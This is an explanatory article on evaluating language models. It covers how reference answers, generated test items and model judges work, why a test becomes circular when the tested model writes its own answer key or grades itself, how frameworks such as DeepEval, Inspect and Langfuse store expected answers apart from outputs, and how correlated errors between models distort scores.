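# Reference Answers and Generated Tests in Language Model Evaluation: How to Keep a Model from Grading Itself

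## The parts of a test, and how a model can end up grading itself

An evaluation of a language model is a test of how well it does some kind of work. The people who run the test put questions to the model, collect the replies and compare them with a standard of what a good reply contains. Researchers use such tests to rank models on general knowledge, translation or programming, and companies use them to find out whether a chatbot gives customers the right information. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as giving a system an input and then applying grading logic to its output.

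Good tests take a lot of human labour. Someone has to think of the questions, work out the correct answers and read the replies. Language models can now do all of this cheaply, and their makers encourage it. Anthropic's documentation for developers suggests asking Claude for more test cases once a team has written a few examples, and OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends using a model to produce varied test data, alongside human expert labellers. This is a problem when the model doing one of these jobs is also the model under test, or is closely related to it. The score then depends partly on whether the model agrees with itself, which it can do even when it is wrong.

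### One question from storage to score

The manual for DeepEval, a software package for testing language model applications, gives an example on its *Single-Turn Test Case* page. A customer asks a shop's chatbot, "What if these shoes don't fit?" Under the shop's policy, every customer can get a full refund within 30 days at no extra cost.

Before running the chatbot, the tester stores the question together with the reply that the chatbot ought to give: "You're eligible for a 30 day refund at no extra cost." A question or task in a test set, with whatever the tester stores about its correct answer, is a test item. Usage varies here. The glossary in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, also lists "sample" and "example", while Anthropic's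 engineers write "task". The stored reply is the reference answer, and all the reference answers of a test set together make up its answer key. The tester can store the policy text too, as the source material on which the answer rests. (In software, all this usually sits in a record that has an empty field for the chatbot's reply.)

During the run, the chatbot receives the question without the reference answer and replies, "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." This reply is the output, and the tested model is whatever produced it, whether a bare model or an application built on one. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, then compares the output with the reference answer and gives a mark, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score is the average mark over all the items.

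Even on this easy item, a program that requires an exact match would fail a correct reply, because the output and the reference answer are worded differently. The output also describes the refund as *full*, a word missing from the reference answer, so a grader has to check the policy to tell whether it is true. The reference answer is a short stand-in for the policy, and the policy takes precedence when the two differ.

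### Grading with and without a reference answer

Reference-based grading compares the output with a reference answer. The comparison can be a simple exact match, which suits multiple-choice questions, or a looser one, for which testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades outputs. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

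Reference-free grading uses no stored answer. The grader works from the question, the output and any source material. For instance, a model judge could check the chatbot's reply against the shop's policy. If the judge receives only the question and the reply, its mark depends on what it has learned about shops in general. This is close to having the judge answer the question and using its answer as the key.

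Testers have decent reasons for doing without references. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that references are expensive to write and that many tasks allow several equally good answers. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) makes the same point about open-ended tasks, where a handful of references cannot cover all the acceptable replies. For example, the chatbot could apologise for a late parcel in many acceptable ways, so no single apology should be the reference answer.

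Some testers instead store a rubric, a list of criteria for the grader to apply. A rubric works much like a reference if it contains the answer, for example by requiring the reply to mention the 30-day limit. If it only requires a clear and polite reply, the grader has to judge the facts itself.

### What "generated" can mean

A "generated test" can mean that a model wrote the questions, wrote the reference answers, or gave the grades. These are separate choices. A model could write two hundred customer questions for the shop while the staff write the answers, or the staff could write both and have a model judge do the grading. Here, a test set is generated if a language model wrote its questions, its reference answers, or both, and that model is the generator. Using a model judge for grading does not make a test set generated.

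Testers can easily lose track of this in practice. DeepEval's *Datasets* describes a tool that turns a company's documents into test items, and a tester who uses such a tool needs to know whether the items come with answers and where those answers came from. Researchers on text generation have a separate term for model-written answers. Ito and colleagues describe "pseudo-references", which come from a model *other than* the one under evaluation or from a simple rule. People who just say "synthetic data" leave out the condition that the model must be a different one.

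*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a Google study mainly about translation, gives separate names to the test-set generator, the target of the test and the evaluator, and to the case where one model both writes the test and grades it. It also helps to distinguish writing questions from writing reference answers, and both from filtering, a step used for many test sets in which models help decide which candidate items to keep.

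| Role | The work, for the shop's chatbot | What the score partly measures if the tested model also does this work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Composes "What if these shoes don't fit?" and others like it | How well the model copes with the kind of question it tends to write |
| Writing reference answers | Supplies the stored reply about refunds | Whether the model gives the same answer twice |
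| Filtering items | Decides which candidate questions stay in the test set | How the model's own answers shaped the selection |
| Being tested | Replies to the question during the run | (This is the performance that the score should measure) |
| Grading | Marks the reply right or wrong | Whether the model, as judge, accepts text that it wrote |

Suppose the tested model writes the questions and the shop's staff answer them from the policy. Each mark is then sound, but the questions may not resemble the ones customers ask. Customers write things like "too small, help", and a model left to itself will probably write something tidier. Xu and colleagues argue that each model has characteristic phrases and a characteristic style, and that it handles text written that way more accurately than other text. Its score would then include a bonus for familiar material. This bonus, measured against an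 independent test set or ranking, is called the generator self-bias.

The problem is worse when the tested model writes the reference answers. Suppose the model has learned from other retailers' websites that shoe shops give 60 days. It writes "60 days" as the reference answer, gives the same answer in the test and gets full marks, while a competitor that correctly answers "30 days" fails. The model may still score below 100%, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. But the lost marks would reflect inconsistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would lose none.

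Filtering can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the rule. Many recent benchmarks drop questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly, to keep the test hard. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works through a made-up panel of four models, where a question stays only if fewer than half of them get it right. Model A's answer affects the selection only when exactly one of the other three models is correct. In that case, the question stays and counts against A if A gets it wrong, but is dropped, with no credit to A, if A gets it right. So being on the panel can never raise A's score on the surviving questions and may well lower it, provided that the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. The effect is reversed when a team uses the tested model to catch faulty items and deletes every item where the model disagrees with the reference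 answer. The model's score then rises sharply because only items it agrees with the key on are left.

When the tested model grades its own answers, it may rate them higher than their quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing search systems, calls this "narcissism" and attributes it to a language model judge's tendency to give high marks to text it would have been likely to produce itself. A simpler problem, unrelated to style, is that the model can repeat its factual errors when it grades. If it answers 60 days, it will most likely mark 60 days as correct, unless someone gives it the policy or a reference answer.

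### Circularity, strict and weak

An evaluation is circular when its standard of correctness depends on the tested model, so that the score partly measures the model's agreement with itself. Dietz and colleagues illustrate this with an example from before language models. BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a search query. If testers declared the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten, whether or not those documents were actually relevant.

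Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, observes that a comparison with an answer key measures performance against that key, "not with respect to the universe". Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs a long-standing series of search evaluations, and points out that one could treat a search system's results as the truth and score the human assessor against them. The arithmetic would work just as well. One side becomes the standard only because evaluators decide to trust it, and they have little reason to trust a key supplied by the model being tested. How far the score then differs from the model's true accuracy depends mostly on how often the key is wrong.

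In the strict sense, circularity means that the model being tested also writes the reference answers or does the grading. Writing only the questions is a different fault, because it skews the sample of questions but doesn't change the standard for judging answers. Some people use the term more loosely. Li, for example, calls it circular analysis to choose test items using the same outputs that are later scored. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading long reports, points out that strict circularity can happen by accident. A shop might buy its chatbot from one supplier and its testing tool from another without knowing that both run on the same model.

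The weaker form arises when a different but related model sets the standard. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that distinct models can be related. One may descend from the other, because its developers trained the older model further or trained a new one on the older one's outputs. Or both may belong to one family, like different sizes of GPT, with a common design and much of the same training text. The paper warns about a case that testers can easily miss, in which a small model learns from text that a large model wrote, and the large model or a relative of it later grades the small one. The small model may have picked up the large one's formatting and phrasing, which can earn it marks unrelated to quality. Since developers rarely publish their training data, an outsider often can't rule this out.

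Models from different companies can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters when a judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge passes a wrong reply whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it cannot reward a right reply to a question it gets wrong itself. Agreement between models is not a problem in itself, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. It is more useful to measure their agreement on mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) does.

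Some published defences against circularity don't rule out shared errors. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) describes a test with model-written reference answers, and argues that it isn't circular because the generator, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline". That rules out the strict form of circularity, but the models can still share errors because separate companies train on much of the same public text. The paper also argues that mistakes in the answer key cannot distort the ranking because they affect all models equally. This seems wrong, since if the key contains the 60-day mistake, a model that makes the same mistake gains a mark and a model that answers correctly loses one.

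It is still worth using separate model families for the different roles. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), which builds tests about data recorded over time, does this and also limits the model that checks the items to surface matters such as ambiguity and relevance. Limiting the checking model may be more useful than separating the families, because it keeps that model's errors from affecting which answers are treated as correct.

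### A generated question with an independent answer

We learn little about a test from knowing only that a model wrote it. Suppose a model writes the question "Can I return trainers after wearing them outdoors?" If a member of staff looks up the policy and stores the answer, the standard comes from outside the model. The same is true of a question about the refund due on a particular order if a program reads the amount from the shop's records. The question may be too easy, or one that no customer would ask, and the tester can check for that by comparing it with real messages. But the mark still shows whether the tested model answered correctly. If the generator instead answers from memory, the mark shows whether the tested model agrees with the generator. A thousand more such questions would only make the estimate of that agreement more precise.

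In a common intermediate arrangement, the generator writes the question and answer with the policy in front of it, and the tested model must answer without the policy. This is consistent with Soboroff's argument that an evaluating model that knows no more than the tested system can only compare one system with another, but one with extra knowledge may provide a useful measurement. A model could even set a fair question for itself if it copied "30 days" from the policy as the reference answer, then answered "60 days" from memory and failed.

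That works as long as the model reads the policy correctly. It doesn't improve the choice of questions, though, and asking for the answer along with the question may make that choice worse. In translation, Xu and colleagues use the term "translatability bias" for a model's tendency to avoid sentences it cannot translate well when it has to supply a translation with each one. In the shop's case, the test might never cover the clause of the policy that the model cannot interpret.

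## Storing questions and expected answers apart from the model's outputs

Most evaluation software stores the questions and reference answers in one record and the tested model's outputs in another. Without this separation, it is hard to repeat a test on a later version of the model, or to find out months later which answer key was used to calculate a score of 87%.

### Goldens and test cases

DeepEval calls a stored item a "golden". A golden needs only an input (the question). The tester can add an expected output (the reference answer), context such as the text of a refund policy, a list of tools the application should use, and comments. The tester can also specify what a reply must and must not do, even without writing a reference answer. In the manual's example, a customer writes "Cancel my subscription", and the chatbot must ask for confirmation and must not claim that it has already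 cancelled the subscription.

The golden has three more fields, which DeepEval's code lists under the comment "Fields that you should ideally not populate". They are for the application's actual output, the passages it retrieved and the tools it used. Each corresponds to a field that the tester fills in. For instance, the context is the policy text that the tester chose, while the retrieved passages are what the chatbot found when it searched the shop's documents. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, comparing the two helps to show whether it searched badly or misread what it found.

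During a run, a short program sends each golden's input to the application and combines the reply with the golden's other fields to make a "test case". *Test Cases, Goldens, and Datasets*, from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, explains that test cases exist only inside a test run and that nobody can edit them afterwards. Testers can edit goldens freely, which makes sense because people do find mistakes in answer keys. But it means that the software protects the application's recorded replies and not the expected answers used to judge them.

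The golden has output fields partly because some testers have already collected outputs. *Curating Datasets*, an older Confident AI page, says testers can import these outputs from a spreadsheet but strongly advises against grading them, since the score would apply to an earlier version of the application.

### The same division in other frameworks

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores each item as a "sample". UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset* lists fields for a sample's input and target but none for an output. The target is the ideal output, given either as a literal value or as a description for a model judge to use. It need not be a correct answer. One example in UK AISI's *Datasets* fills the target from a column named "answer_matching_behavior", so a match there would show that the model behaves in a certain way, whether or not that behavior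 is desirable.

In the evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI, the question and answer instead sit in the same dataset row, and the tester writes two templates to separate them. lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* calls these `doc_to_text`, which builds the prompt, and `doc_to_target`, which picks out the answer. In a yes-or-no reading test, the first template produces a passage, a question and the word "Answer:", and the second produces the label. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, a scorer then compares the model's response with the target. The separation depends on writing the templates correctly, since naming the answer's column in `doc_to_text` by mistake would put the answer into the prompt.

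HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), stores an input with a list of "references", which in a multiple-choice test include the wrong options, and tags the correct one. It stores the model's reply in a separate object, according to Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, a page marked as possibly out of date. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so it is now more useful for understanding old results than for starting a new project.

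Two other tools make this separation more explicit. Pydantic's *Core Concepts*, the guide to the Python package Pydantic Evals, separates the definition of a test from its execution and results. The software gives the application only the inputs and writes the application's outputs to a report. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language model applications, takes the separation further. In its *Experiments Data Model*, the record that links a stored item to a run contains only identifiers for the item, the run and the trace. The trace is a log of what the application did while it answered, and it contains the output.

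| Framework | Question | Expected answer | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | `input` | `expected_output` | `actual_output` in a test case |
| UK AISI's Inspect | `input` | `target` | The log of the run |
| lm-evaluation-harness | `doc_to_text` | `doc_to_target` | A response, which goes to the scorer |
| Stanford CRFM's HELM | `input` | A reference with a "correct" tag | `RequestResult` |
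| Pydantic Evals | `inputs` | `expected_output` | `output` in the report |
| Langfuse | `input` | `expectedOutput` | A trace |

*Evaluation*, from the documentation for Google's Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, distinguishes two ways of running a test. In inference-based evaluation, the software sends stored questions to the application and grades the new replies. The reference answer plays no part in producing the reply and goes unchanged to the grader. Raw evaluation grades replies that already exist, such as last week's conversations with customers, so it can show how the application did last week but not how a new version would do. The file that Genkit extracts from an application's logs has fields for the input, output and context, but none for a reference. Anyone who wants reference-based grading must therefore get the reference from somewhere else, and the logged output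 is the easiest thing to copy.

### Why testers keep them apart

The most practical reason to store goldens apart from outputs is that a team can test every new version of its application on the same goldens. In an example from Pydantic's guide, one version of a function converts text to capitals and a second version also adds an exclamation mark. On the same stored item, the first version scores 100% and the second 0%. The two scores are comparable only because the item stayed the same. Genkit's comparison screen enforces this by accepting only runs from one dataset.

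Writing down the expected answer first also guards against persuasive but wrong outputs. A tester who reads "You have 60 days to return them" before settling on the right answer may well accept it, because many shops give 60 days. If "30 day refund" is already in the record, the tester can see the conflict, and someone has to check the policy.

The tested model should not see the answer key, and software can withhold the answer only if it is stored in a designated field. A multiple-choice prompt has to include the right answer among the options, so the tester withholds which option is correct.

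Finally, stored items can be versioned. Langfuse introduced automatic versioning in December 2025 (Marlies, 2025, *Dataset Item Versioning*). Adding, changing, deleting or archiving an item now creates a new version of the dataset, and Langfuse's *Datasets* explains how to rerun an experiment on the items as they were at a given time. Inspect lets a tester specify the exact revision of a dataset to load from Hugging Face, a public library of models and data. EleutherAI asks contributors to raise a task's version number when a change breaks comparison with earlier results.

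These histories don't always last. Datadog, another monitoring company, keeps a superseded version for 90 days after its last use and may then delete it, according to its *Datasets* page. An outsider who questions a score six months later could find the answer key deleted, so a team that publishes scores should keep its own copy.

### One item, two versions

For the shop's question, "What if these shoes don't fit?", the tester gives the item an identifier, such as returns-014, and stores the reference answer and the text of the policy, which allows returns within 30 days. Version 1 of the chatbot answers correctly. The developers then switch to a newer model and give it friendlier instructions, and version 2 gets the return period wrong.

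| Moment | Expected answer in returns-014 | Output in the run's record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before version 1 runs | "You're eligible for a 30 day refund at no extra cost." | Empty | None |
| After version 1 runs | Unchanged | "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." | 1 |
| Before version 2 runs | Unchanged | Empty, in a new record | None |
| After version 2 runs | Unchanged | "No problem! You have 60 days to send them back for a full refund." | 0 |

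The tester now has one item and two run records, and can see that the update broke something. If the second output had replaced the first in a single record, the tester would have lost the evidence that the chatbot once got this right.

Suppose the shop later extends its returns period to 60 days. The tester should edit the reference answer, since the policy has changed. Because both old outputs were saved, the tester can grade them against the new reference answer without running either version again, which helps if version 1 is no longer available. The two marks swap, so version 2 now gets a 1 for an answer that was wrong when it gave it. Neither mark means much unless the dataset's version is recorded next to it.

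### How the separation fails in practice

The simplest mistake is to copy old outputs into the field for expected answers. LangChain's *How to create and manage datasets programmatically* includes sample code that does this in LangSmith, the company's testing and monitoring product. The code fetches an application's past runs, drops those that ended in an error, and saves the remaining outputs as the dataset's reference outputs. An error here means a technical fault, so the code keeps runs in which the chatbot wrongly promises 60 days. If the shop's tester runs this code on version 2's logs while the policy still says 30 days, "60 days" becomes the reference answer. Version 2 can then pass by repeating its mistake, while version 1 fails for correctly saying 30 days.

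Such a dataset can legitimately be used to check whether an update changed the chatbot's replies, much as programmers use regression tests, which preserve a program's bugs along with everything else. But a match then shows only that the reply is the same as before, so it would be wrong to report the percentage of matches as accuracy.

Adding traces one at a time, or by an automatic rule, can have the same result. Datadog describes the expected output as the ideal answer, "also called *ground truth*", but also tells users that they can store the application's actual output there. When a user adds a trace to a dataset, the software extracts its input, output and metadata. A Datadog record has no separate field for the actual output, so it presumably goes in the expected output field. Datadog also suggests a rule that collects 10% of the traces with failed evaluations, and LangChain's *Create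 and manage datasets in the UI* suggests collecting those with low feedback scores. Such traces are a good source of questions, because real users asked them and the application struggled to answer, but a bad source of expected answers. If nobody corrects a reply that a customer complained about, the test will penalise a later version of the application for giving a better one.

LangSmith lets the tester add a run to a dataset without editing it first. In Datadog, datasets filled by an automatic rule are read-only, so the tester has to copy them before correcting anything. LangSmith does better with whole conversations, which it saves as input with no reference output. I'd expect most careful teams to want the workflow Langfuse describes, which is to pick out traces where the application did badly, then have an expert add the expected output.

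Editing reference answers after reading the model's outputs can bias the score, even when each edit is correct. Suppose a test has 100 items, 10 of them with wrong reference answers, and the model scores 80. On six of the faulty items, the model was right but lost the mark. On the other four, it gave the same wrong answer as the reference and gained a mark. A tester who checks only the model's failures will find the six and raise the score to 86, leaving the four undeserved marks in place. Checking every item would have given 82. The bias gets worse if the tester corrects the score this way for a new version of the model but not for the old one.

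To fix this, testers should check passes as well as failures, decide each correction from the policy (preferably without seeing the output), and regrade every version with the corrected key. They should also watch for accidental edits. In MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, uploading a record with the same input as an existing one updates the existing record instead of adding another, according to MLflow's *Evaluation Datasets SDK Reference*. A script can therefore overwrite a reference answer that a person wrote, and the only visible sign may be a new name and time in the last-update fields.

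Lastly, the reference answer can end up in the prompt. Langfuse passes the whole stored item, including the expected output, to the application's test function, and the sample code in its manual returns that expected output as a placeholder. A function that pastes the whole item into the prompt also exposes the answer, and this mistake is harder to spot than the placeholder. Inspect copies any files listed with a sample into the closed environment where the model works, so the model could read a solution file on that list. In EleutherAI's harness, prompts may include a few solved examples to show the format, and the tester should draw them from a different part of the dataset than the test questions.

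The source material can leak too. If the tester passes the stored policy text to a chatbot that is supposed to find the policy by itself, the score doesn't measure whether the chatbot can find it. Datadog defines the input as all the information the application can access in a task, which is a good rule for deciding what to pass. Reading some prompts as the model receives them also helps catch leaks. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* gives a command for inspecting them, and with other tools the tester can search the logged prompts for the text of the reference answers.

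### Who wrote the expected answer

A team can avoid all of these failures and still have a circular test if the tested model wrote the reference answers. This can happen even when the answers were written before the run, kept out of the prompt, and stored in a versioned dataset. A field named "expected output" shows how the grader will use the text, but not where the text came from.

Some software records the origin of an item, though not always reliably. MLflow labels each record with a source, such as a person, a document or a trace. If the uploader doesn't state a source, the software infers one, and it labels any record that has an expected answer as HUMAN, on the assumption that a person has reviewed it. A script that uploads two hundred answers written by a model would produce two hundred records marked as human work, unless its author overrode the default. Each record can also have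 only one type of source, so it can't show that a question came from a customer and its answer from a model. The "created by" field doesn't help, because it identifies the user who created the record.

LangSmith tags an item as "synthetic" when its own tool for generating examples produced it. The tag helps a little, but to judge whether the generator is related to the tested model, a reader also needs the generator's name and version. LangChain's *Example data format* lists the times when an item was created and last modified, which can show that the answer is older than the run. But as the Monday example shows, an older answer can still come from the same model.

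A sample record in MLflow's *Evaluation Dataset Concepts* comes closer to what is needed, with the address of the annotator, a geography expert, and the date of the annotation. A fuller set of provenance fields for the shop's item might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the question | A customer, in a logged chat | Whether real users ask this |
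| Author of the reference answer | A named member of the returns staff | Whether a model wrote the standard |
| Model version, if a model wrote either | Exact name and release, with the prompt and any documents it received | Whether it is the tested model or a relative |
| Source | Returns policy, seventh edition, section 2 | Whether the answer is true |
| Date | When the author wrote the answer | Whether it came before the outputs |
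| Reviewer | A second member of staff, who saw the policy but no outputs | Whether anyone checked it independently |
| Edits | Who changed the answer, when and why | Whether someone fitted the key to a model |

The question and the answer need separate author fields because they often have different authors. Most of the frameworks above have no dedicated fields for all this information, but DeepEval, Inspect, Pydantic Evals and Langfuse accept free-form metadata, so the main obstacle to recording it is habit. The entries are reliable only if the people who make them are honest, and a reviewer's name doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the item.

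When an item comes from a real conversation, Langfuse can store the identifier of the original trace with it. An auditor can then open that trace and compare the application's reply with the reference answer. If a long reference answer matches the reply word for word, someone almost certainly copied it.

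## Calculating what a score means when the model wrote the answer key

If the tested model wrote the reference answers earlier, its score is the share of questions on which it gave the same answer twice. A simple calculation shows how far this share can be from the model's accuracy, and it also covers answer keys written by a different model. The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, that the grader recognises an answer in any wording, and that the model answers each question without seeing what it said before.

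### The chance of giving the same answer twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the shop's chatbot, answering from memory, gives the correct returns period, 30 days, 70% of the time and says 60 days the other 30%. The tester stores one reply as the reference answer and later collects another as the output. Both replies are "30 days" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are "60 days" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The output therefore matches the reference answer 58% of the time.

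For any question, the chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers that the model might give. The expected score is the average of these sums:

expected score = average over questions of (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

This formula measures the chatbot's consistency and doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the shop changed its policy to 60 days, the chatbot's accuracy on this question would fall from 70% to 30%, but its expected score on its own key would still be 58%.

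*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare two ways of testing a group of models: either each model writes its own key, or a model picked at random from the group writes it. The average score is at least as high when models write their own keys, and the two averages are equal only if all the models give the same answers with the same probabilities. Individual models can be exceptions. The chatbot above scores 58% on its own key but would score 70% on the key of a model that always says 30 days.

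### A model that is 70% accurate and scores 90%

Consider a model that is always right on 60% of the questions in a test. On another 20%, it always gives the same wrong answer. On the last 20%, it gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half.

| Kind of question | Share of the test | Model's true accuracy | Model's score on its own key | Score of an always-right model on that key |
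|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always the same wrong answer | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Evenly split | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole test | 100% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The model gains 20 points, all from questions it always gets wrong. A second model that never makes a mistake scores only 70%, because 30% of the reference answers are wrong. The test therefore ranks the weaker model higher.

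Another model might have a 70% chance of getting each question right, with only one possible wrong answer per question. It has the same accuracy, but like the chatbot it scores 58% on its own key, 12 points below its true accuracy. Its mistakes vary between attempts, so it often contradicts its own reference answers.

Whether a question raises or lowers the score depends on the probability *a* that the model gets it right. The model gains an undeserved mark when the key and the output contain the same wrong answer, and loses a deserved one when the key is wrong and the output is right. With only one possible wrong answer, the net effect is (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*a*), and spreading the errors over several wrong answers lowers it. Therefore, only questions that the model gets wrong more than half the time can inflate the score, and they inflate it most when the model tends to give the same wrong answer.

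Real models tend to repeat themselves. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven open-weight models each judged 250 items several times, and a model's judgements of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting. The models were checking answers, which may differ from producing them. But Yuan and colleagues found that wrong reference answers were the largest cause of models' raised scores on tests the models had generated themselves.

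### When a different model wrote the key

If another model wrote the key, the output matches it in two cases:

expected score = P(both right) + P(both give the same wrong answer)

The model's true accuracy is the chance that both are right, plus the chance that the model is right and the key is wrong. Subtracting this from the score leaves:

score − accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, key wrong)

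All the distortion comes from questions where the key is wrong, so it can't be larger than the key's error rate.

In the simplest case, the two models' errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives a formula for the agreement to expect by chance when each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options per question, it is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). On a four-option test with a key that is 90% accurate, a model with 70% accuracy scores 0.63 + 0.01, or 64%. A model with 80% accuracy scores about 73%, and one that is always right scores 90%. All three scores are too low, but their order is right. When errors are unrelated in this way, mistakes in the key leave the ranking intact, as the engineering benchmark discussed earlier assumed.

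A key that is 90% accurate can reverse a ten-point difference between two models when their errors are related to the key's. If the 70% model repeats every mistake in the key, it scores 80%. If an 80% model is right wherever the key is wrong, it loses ten points for those correct answers and scores 70%.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models are wrong together from their error rates, *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

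P(both wrong) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

On true-or-false questions, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. If the answer key is 90% accurate and the model being tested is 70% accurate, the model scores 66% when their errors are unrelated, 73% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 76% when the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using small classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. In this example, taking the key from another family would remove only part of the inflation.

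Their own data show even less benefit from switching families. Pairs from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's error rate matters about as much as how closely the errors are related, so a less accurate model from another family can easily be a worse source of answers.

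### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where random guessing among the wrong options would give a third, and 42.3% on Hugging Face, where it would give 12.7%. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways.

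When two models both got a question wrong, having the same provider raised the chance that they gave the same answer by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was also associated with about 5.5 more points of agreement, so two strong models from different companies can agree more often when both are wrong than two weak ones from the same company. Some pairs' agreement is hard to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

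How much the 60% figure inflates a score depends on how often the two models fail on the same questions. In the four-option example above, replacing the chance rate of one third with 60% raises the 70% model's score only from 64% to 64.8% if the two models fail independently. If the model fails on every question where the key is wrong, its score is 76%. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure both how often models fail together and how often their wrong answers then match. They tested 38 models on ten groups of benchmarks, asking each question five times. Their main statistic, the rate of identical wrong answers among cases where at least one model is wrong, is the product of the two.

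Kim and colleagues also took the most accurate model from each provider on HELM as a judge, marked all the other models against its answers, and compared the results with the models' true accuracy. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. A weak model is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so it loses few marks to the judge's mistakes, while a stronger model loses many. An older model's answers are therefore a particularly bad key for testing whether a new model is better.

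*Great Models Think Alike* contains an example of a judge ranking the weaker of two models higher. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked free-text answers to difficult exam questions using only its own knowledge. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, marked with the official key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, and the judge may have favored Qwen2.5-7B's style as well as sharing its errors.

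### Whether errors are converging across providers

If more accurate models share more mistakes, the problem should grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. It found that the more accurate models had more similar errors, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. However, it compared strong and weak models at a single point in time, and those models are now old.

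Studies from 2026 give strong evidence that newer models from different companies still tend to fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In a smaller group of 15 models, the correlation between errors on a mixture of tests was 0.528 within model families and 0.459 across them. On a harder one, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, so an answer key made by voting would have been less accurate than one from that model alone.

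Models that act as judges also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that gives only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. Recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

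Some of the reported figures for shared errors are probably too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Mistakes in official answer keys can also inflate the figures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, the source of the Hugging Face questions. When several models correctly reject such an answer, they seem to share an error.

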